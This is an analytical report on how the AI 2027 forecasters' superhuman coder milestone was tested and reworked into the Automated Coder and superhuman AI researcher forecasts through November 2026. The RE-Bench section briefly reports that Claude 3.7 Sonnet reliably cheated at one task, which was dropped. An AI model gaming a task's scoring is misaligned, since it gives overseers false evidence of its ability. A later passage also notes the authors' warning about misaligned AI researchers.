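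A computational physicist who went through the model's code in mid-2025 objected to the accelerating curve because it reaches infinity on the same date even if AI's current time horizon is a nanosecond. The physicist also saw little evidence for choosing it over other curves that fit the past equally well. Lifland had already written in the forecast's May update that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also lower the chance that growth is already accelerating. In that update, the chance of acceleration rose as horizons lengthened.

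The physicist also found that the forecasting model hadn't produced the curve on a graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had been using to compare new AI models with AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that the curve didn't closely represent the forecasting model's typical path to an SC in March 2027, and apologized. A new AI that landed on the curve was therefore poor evidence for the forecast, although it had looked like a small sign that the SC was on schedule.

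### RE-Bench and the gaps after it

Lifland gave more weight to a second method, which lists the differences between benchmark tasks and real work one by one. The time horizon method instead allows for them all by raising the threshold. The second method starts from METR's RE-Bench, whose tasks include writing training scripts and making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because a model could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

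The median human score was 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. The best AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, which is higher than about 95% of human attempts and roughly what they thought the best human would average in eight hours.

RE-Bench saturation does have a resolution rule, which the authors copied from a survey of AI forecasters. The AI may use tools and pick the best of several attempts, because the humans could also check their scores as they worked. It must have no systematic unfair advantage, such as internet access that the humans lacked. Its compute may not cost more than the wages of a human doing the same task equally well.

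A curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores put saturation in 2026. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. The physicist criticized the forecast for presenting the curve prominently when the simulation used only the forecasters' own ranges. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that adjusting a fitted curve by judgment was reasonable, but said they should have explained it more clearly. They also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizon study.

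In any case, saturation would show only that an SC was some way off. Lifland and Jurkovic expected agents at that level to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. They listed seven gaps that would remain and estimated the size of each in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Each test includes the ones before it, so an AI must pass them in order.

| Gap | What the AI must do to cross it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
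|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Many kinds of AI research software projects that take humans about a month, with 80% reliability, at human cost and speed. It changes up to 10,000 lines in files totaling 20,000, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebase complexity | The same, but changing over 20,000 lines in files totaling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | The same, without the automatic tests and with only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
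| Parallel projects | The same, on separate projects whose code has to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The same, on the exact projects AGI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The same, with 30 times as many agents as human engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknowns | Be an SC | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The median of the total would be somewhat higher, because each estimate has a long upper tail. For example, Lifland's interval for missing feedback runs from 0.8 to 45 months. The gaps would take less calendar time than this if AI sped up research.

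The later tests are harder to carry out. Someone could build a benchmark for the first two gaps, given enough large codebases and engineers willing to spend a month on a task. A task with a vague goal and no automatic tests needs human judges, and only an AGI company can test an AI on the company's current projects. The last gap has no separate test, because the forecasters used it to allow for obstacles they hadn't thought of. An AI could therefore pass all six tests and still not be an SC, and only applying the original definition would show whether it was.

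The forecasters also don't seem to have had quite the same tests in mind. The published test for codebase complexity involves more than 500,000 lines, but FutureSearch refers to a requirement of 100,000 lines when reasoning about it, as does Lifland when reasoning about parallel projects. This is a small slip in a forecast with such wide intervals, but a bet on one of these milestones would have to specify the number of lines.

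### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

FutureSearch's forecasters gave the shortest estimate for the time horizon gap and the longest for every other gap. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch endorsed the method in a LessWrong post and explained where its forecasters disagreed with the numbers.

The biggest disagreement was about missing feedback. AI companies train their systems on feedback from human raters, from models that imitate raters, or from automatic checks such as software tests. Schwarz argued that if a project takes a person six months, researchers may need about that long to produce training examples or check the results, so developing an AI that can do the project is unlikely to take much less time. FutureSearch's forecasters also noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success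 came from adjusting settings and rechecking the score, which they couldn't do on a task that didn't provide a score.

Lifland shared part of this worry. He had repeatedly seen AI improve faster than he expected on tasks that are easy to check, but affect real work less than he would have predicted. But he thought that an AI capable of month-long projects would already have had to cope with a lot of poor feedback, so it would have closed most of the gap. Jurkovic looked at METR's "messier" tasks, which resemble real work more closely. AI performance on these lagged performance on the tidier tasks by about seven months for tasks longer than an hour, and by 15 months for shorter ones. Jurkovic gave more weight to the longer tasks because they are closer to what an SC has to do, but both figures come from very few models.

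For codebase complexity, Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated the trend in how many lines of code AI could handle. Schwarz thought changing 20,000 lines in a huge codebase was a different kind of task, for which companies might have to create artificial training examples. For cost and speed, FutureSearch expected the price of generated text to fall about tenfold a year, rather than the roughly 50-fold Epoch AI had measured. FutureSearch estimated 13.5 months and Lifland 6.9. Lifland later corrected his estimate to between 0.7 and 1.9 years (about 8 to 23 months), a range that includes FutureSearch's figure but not his original one.

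Schwarz's main candidate for an unforeseen obstacle was teamwork. Setting priorities and communicating with colleagues takes a lot of intelligence in real software engineering. The SC definition leaves the direction of research to humans, but the agents would still have to organize their own work. In Schwarz's example of speeding up a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a chip, they would have to decide which approach to try first, which agent does which part and how to put the parts together.

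This is a good objection to the tests as well as the dates. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at once, and a benchmark that tests one agent at a time can't show whether agents duplicate work or break each other's code. The main definition has the same weakness, because it averages what each agent accomplishes. The appendix to the timelines forecast is better on this point, because it compares the SC with all the company's programmers combined.

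### The forecasts of April and May 2025

The overall forecasts were later than the results of the models because they allowed for outside influences such as geopolitics and the economy.

| Median year for the first SC | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method, April | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps, April | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall forecast, April (80% interval) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
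| Time horizon method, May | 2029 | – | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps, May | 2030 | – | – |

2027 could still be among the most likely years even though none of the overall medians is 2027. The median is the year by which the chance of an SC reaches 50%, and the most likely year can come well before it if the later probability is spread over decades. Suppose the chance is 10% in 2026, 18% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, with the rest scattered over the following years. The median is then 2030, but the most likely year is 2027. Lifland's April results from RE-Bench and the gaps had this shape, with a median of December 2028 and a most likely year of 2027.

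On 7 May, Lifland published an update that moved the median back by 18 months for the time horizon method and 15 months for the gaps method. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which accounted for 13 and 8 of those months respectively. The most likely year became 2027 under the time horizon method and roughly a tie between 2027 and 2028 under the gaps method. The update didn't change the definition of an SC or the tests for the gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland later told the physicist that the updated models still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of an SC by the end of 2027. They conceded that parts of the model had little data behind them, but didn't think anyone could forecast the milestone without relying on judgment.

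### Bets and forecasting questions

In its *About Us*, the AI Futures Project invited people who disagreed with a forecast to bet against the team. It also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast. It proposed no specific bet on the superhuman coder and gave no rule for deciding one.

The forecasting site Metaculus opened a series of questions about the scenario in June 2025. In the announcement, *Forecast AI 2027*, ChristianWilliams (2025) thanked the AI 2027 team for their input. The questions were to cover AI capabilities, the race between countries and government oversight, but the announcement doesn't set out a test for an SC.

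The closest thing to a public bet is Manifold's play-money market *As predicted by AI 2027...* (2025), which asks whether AI will be better at coding than every living person by January 2027. Its creator based it on a chart beside the story that puts AI's coding ability in January 2027 above that of any living person. The market resolves as "yes" on 1 February 2027 if there is no economically valuable coding task that a person can demonstrably do and an AI cannot. One unsaturated benchmark with a task that a human can complete is enough for a "no".

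In April 2025 the creator clarified that AI must be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing and monitoring systems, except for work specific to AI research. An early version of the page shows a 32% chance of "yes", which had fallen to 8% by the time of a later listing, Accrue's *Richard Branman*.

This market can't settle whether an SC exists. It exempts the work that defines an SC, and it has no requirements for speed, number of agents or compute. An AI that matched every developer at ordinary human speed could make the market resolve as "yes" without being an SC. A company could also have an SC in secret while the market resolved as "no", either because the public models were weaker or because someone found one task outside AI research that the AI couldn't do.

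## The move from superhuman coder to Automated Coder, December 2025 to November 2026

At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) merged AI 2027's timelines and takeoff forecasts into a single model. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace an AGI company's entire coding staff. It still includes dates for the earlier milestone, the superhuman coder (SC), but mainly for comparison with the old forecasts.

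Under the exact test, an AI counts as an AC if a present-day company could remove all its human coders, run the AI on up to 5% of its compute, and work as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simpler version: an AC exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This version doesn't mention the 5%, and it depends on what the company would prefer, which could involve more than output. For example, a company might keep a slightly less productive human staff because it trusts them more.

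An Automated Coder has to match only the company's actual coding staff, while a superhuman coder has to match a staff 30 times as large, made up of copies of the company's best engineer working 30 times as fast.

Suppose a company with 1,000 engineers can run 2,000 agents on 5% of its compute, and each agent can do the full range of the company's coding about as well and as fast as its average engineer. The company has an Automated Coder, because the agents get roughly twice as much done as the engineers. It doesn't have a superhuman coder, which would take 30,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Buying more chips would let the company run more agents, but they would still be too slow.

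The forecast dates for the two milestones are closer than this suggests. With Lifland's settings, the December model's median date for an AC was late 2030, and its date for an SC was the end of 2031. The one-year gap is approximate because the AC date comes from many simulations and the SC date from a single run with median settings. Lifland later called the SC "somewhat stronger" than the AC.

The authors said little about why they switched. In a footnote, they mention only that the AC has a weaker efficiency requirement, and Kokotajlo thought it was the more appropriate milestone. The new model probably made the old definition less useful too. In 2025 the authors had to estimate a progress multiplier for each milestone, so it helped to define an AI with a very large effect on research. The new model calculates the speedup continuously from coding labor, research taste and compute, so they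 no longer need a special value at the SC.

They weakened the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in the same way. It no longer needs the 30-fold speed and numbers that Kokotajlo and Lifland required in 2025. Using 1% of the company's compute, it must match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as good as the company's top researcher. It must also qualify as an AC. Under the 2025 definitions, an SC could not arrive later than an SAR, but now an AI could become an SAR without ever having run fast enough, or in enough copies, to be an SC.

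### The speedup bug and diminishing returns

With Lifland's median settings, the old time horizon method predicted an SC in January 2027 if horizons grew at an accelerating rate. On the same assumption, the new model predicts one in December 2031. Only 0.6 years of the difference came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland expected. Other changes to the settings added about 0.4 years. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did counting the compute needed for experiments. The remaining two years came from projecting that AIs would speed up research less before an SC arrives.

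Part of that smaller speedup came from fixing a bug. The old model used effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic improvements, to measure how close an AI was to an SC. In the model, an AI halfway there provided half of the SC's speedup on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the speedup rises from 1 (no speedup) to 8.5, Lifland's 2025 median for the SC, the halfway AI makes research √8.5 ≈ 2.9 times as fast. The AI Futures Project found that a bug in this step had made the intermediate speedups too high, so the simulated AIs contributed too much to the research that led to the SC. The team attributed half of the difference between the old and new speedups to the bug and half to its choice of an optimistic curve.

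The other part was diminishing returns, which Lifland had begun to address in May 2025. The original model implied that if AI permanently doubled the amount of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, further improvements become harder to find.

For example, suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the company's research also grows 1.5-fold a year, efficiency doubles once a year. Now suppose AI keeps the amount of research at twice what it would otherwise have been. Efficiency at first improves twice as fast, but the company reaches the harder problems sooner, and the pace falls back towards one doubling a year. The company's lead over where it would have been levels off at about 1.7 years, since 1.5^1.7 ≈ 2. To keep accelerating, the company needs AIs that keep getting better at research.

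The new model also made a fast takeoff after the SC less likely. Extra coding helps less and less as experiments compete for compute, so the fastest takeoffs depend on research taste. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last, whereas in the 2025 forecast each took about 30% less time. The doublings still got faster in 38% of the new simulations.

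### From a three-year horizon to no clear horizon

The December model still relied on METR's time horizons to predict when an AC would arrive. This made Kokotajlo uneasy, because he didn't know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether an AC might need a horizon of 100 years. He also feared that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are much more expensive to build and time people on. His forecast depended heavily on whether growth in horizons accelerated. Assuming a constant pace instead, with his other settings unchanged, delayed the AC's predicted arrival by five years, to 2034.

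In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, citing "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. At that pace, the horizon would take just over six months, or about 1.6 doublings, to grow from one year to three. His median forecast for the AC became about a year and a half earlier, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the lower threshold probably accounts for less than half of the change.

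Lowering a threshold after seeing a new model can be sensible, because if the model is more useful at work than its time horizon suggested, a shorter horizon may be enough. But changing the threshold this way means the horizon couldn't serve as a fixed test of whether the milestone had arrived.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described it as unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to an AC. Kokotajlo had explained the difficulty in December. On a natural reading, an AI's time horizon is the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a human. An AI that is better than humans at coding tasks of every length never reaches that point, so its horizon is infinite.

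### Coding uplift and revenue

The August update added two other ways to predict the AC. Its preferred measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at an AGI company. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the update extrapolated the amount above 1. If uplift rises from 1.5 to 2 and then to 3, the amount above 1 doubles each time, from 0.5 to 1 to 2.

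Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months, and thought an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

An AI that only equals the human staff when working alone can still give an uplift of 20, because uplift measures what the engineers and the AI achieve together. Suppose the AI does 95% of the coding almost instantly but is very slow at the rest. The engineers have to do only 5% of the work, so the whole job goes 20 times as fast. Without the engineers, the AI has to do that 5% itself, and it is an AC only if it can do so in the time the engineers would have needed for the whole job without AI.

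The full model's median for this uplift is 32. The authors use a lower figure in the simple version because the full model ignores the possibility of using AI on tasks it does less efficiently than people. The choice makes little difference, as these results for a five-month doubling time show:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Months until uplift reaches 20 | Months until uplift reaches 32 |
|---|---|---|
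| 1.04 | 44 | 48 |
| 2 | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 |

This improves on the time horizon method, in which the authors disagreed enormously about the threshold. But the date now depends on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. The table's values of 1.04 and 4 come from evidence Kokotajlo considered. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, while the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff was 4.

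To measure uplift directly, researchers need engineers to do some of their work without AI. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. This problem is likely to get worse as AI becomes more useful, since the engineers who gain most from it have the strongest reason to refuse to work without it.

Surveys avoid the problem but rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) criticized the sample size, questions and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, from February. Kokotajlo expected Anthropic's employees to overestimate uplift, but argued that a constant bias would still leave a rapid upward trend. That trend is uncertain, however, because it compares a median of 1.25 among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool in September 2025 with a geometric mean of 4 in the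 April survey. Some of the increase could come from the differences in statistics and groups of people.

The full model uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI has automated, rather than assuming a constant doubling time. The curve would eventually pass 100%. If it leveled off at exactly 100%, humans would always remain better at some important tasks, which the authors find unrealistic. With this curve, uplift grows faster as an AC approaches.

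For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project related the leading AI developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The project extended this relationship and guessed how much the developer would be earning when it first had an AC. Revenue is the least direct of the three measures of coding ability. It is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute the company uses to serve customers.

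All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It isn't a strong reason, because the same people guessed the thresholds for all three methods. They acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift settings.

| Median date for an AC | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
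|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 (80% interval) | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, for example. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the team's estimate was 70% to 90%.

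### Why the November forecasts are about researchers

On 10 November 2026, the team published new forecasts in response to evidence from inside Anthropic. METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

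In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The team calculated that reality was five months ahead of AI 2027 by this measure, although three months earlier they had judged it to be behind.

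A 1.7-fold speedup of all progress requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity, because progress also depends on compute. If growing compute accounts for half of progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in 2025, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast as without AI. This 2.4-fold speedup is roughly half the progress multiplier of 5 that they gave the SC.

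The update's main forecasts are for the SAR and for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The SAR fits the new evidence better than a coding milestone does, because METR estimated the pace of research as a whole. The SAR is also central to the authors' warning, since they think companies are not on track to align one and that using a misaligned SAR to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. By then, research taste also seemed less likely to come long after coding. In August, Halstead had noted preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste tasks with checkable answers.

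Lifland and colleagues describe the SAR as roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This has the same form as the simpler AC definition, but the AI has to beat those researchers rather than the company's own staff. They all now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. An SAR has to qualify as an AC under the December definition, so they should also expect an AC by the end of 2027.

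| Method | Predicted date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress can accelerate without more chips | 2027 |
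| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method needs the most caution. The authors ran their model with many different settings and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. But such a large speedup was very unlikely under the model, so the runs they kept have unusual settings, and the authors were trying to work out why the model had been wrong. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date became later, because this implied slower growth than in most of those runs.

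Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modeling might contain errors but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Outsiders can't fully check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

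METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thought that more compute for experiments was a likely cause. If so, AI may have contributed less to the acceleration, which would make the 1.7 too high. Tadepalli also pointed out that METR's report is about automating AI research and can't show how quickly an SAR would lead to TED-AI, which may require data from fields outside AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

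### METR's new time horizons and the 2025 thresholds

Ten days after the update, METR released new time horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. Jurkovic co-wrote the paper.

New horizons are not directly comparable with the 2025 thresholds for an SC, partly because they may use different success rates. Jurkovic's median threshold was 240 working hours, with a lower bound of 16, both at 80% success. A model with a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success would fall below that lower bound if its horizon at 80% were a quarter as long, or about 7 hours. That was the ratio in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%.

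METR has also added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The measured horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's earlier tasks, the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. Lifland had raised his threshold to 10 years partly to allow for weaknesses in the old tasks, so he might choose a different number for the new ones.

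Suppose, using the same imagined model, that the 80% horizon is 7 hours in November 2026 and doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April. It would then reach Jurkovic's 240 hours in summer 2028. It would not reach the one year, or 2,000 hours, that Kokotajlo then required for an AC until summer 2029. For an SAR to arrive in 2027, as in the November forecast, horizons would have to start out longer or grow much faster, or an AC would have to need a much shorter horizon.

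METR also tested judgment, which matters more for an SAR than for an AC. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.
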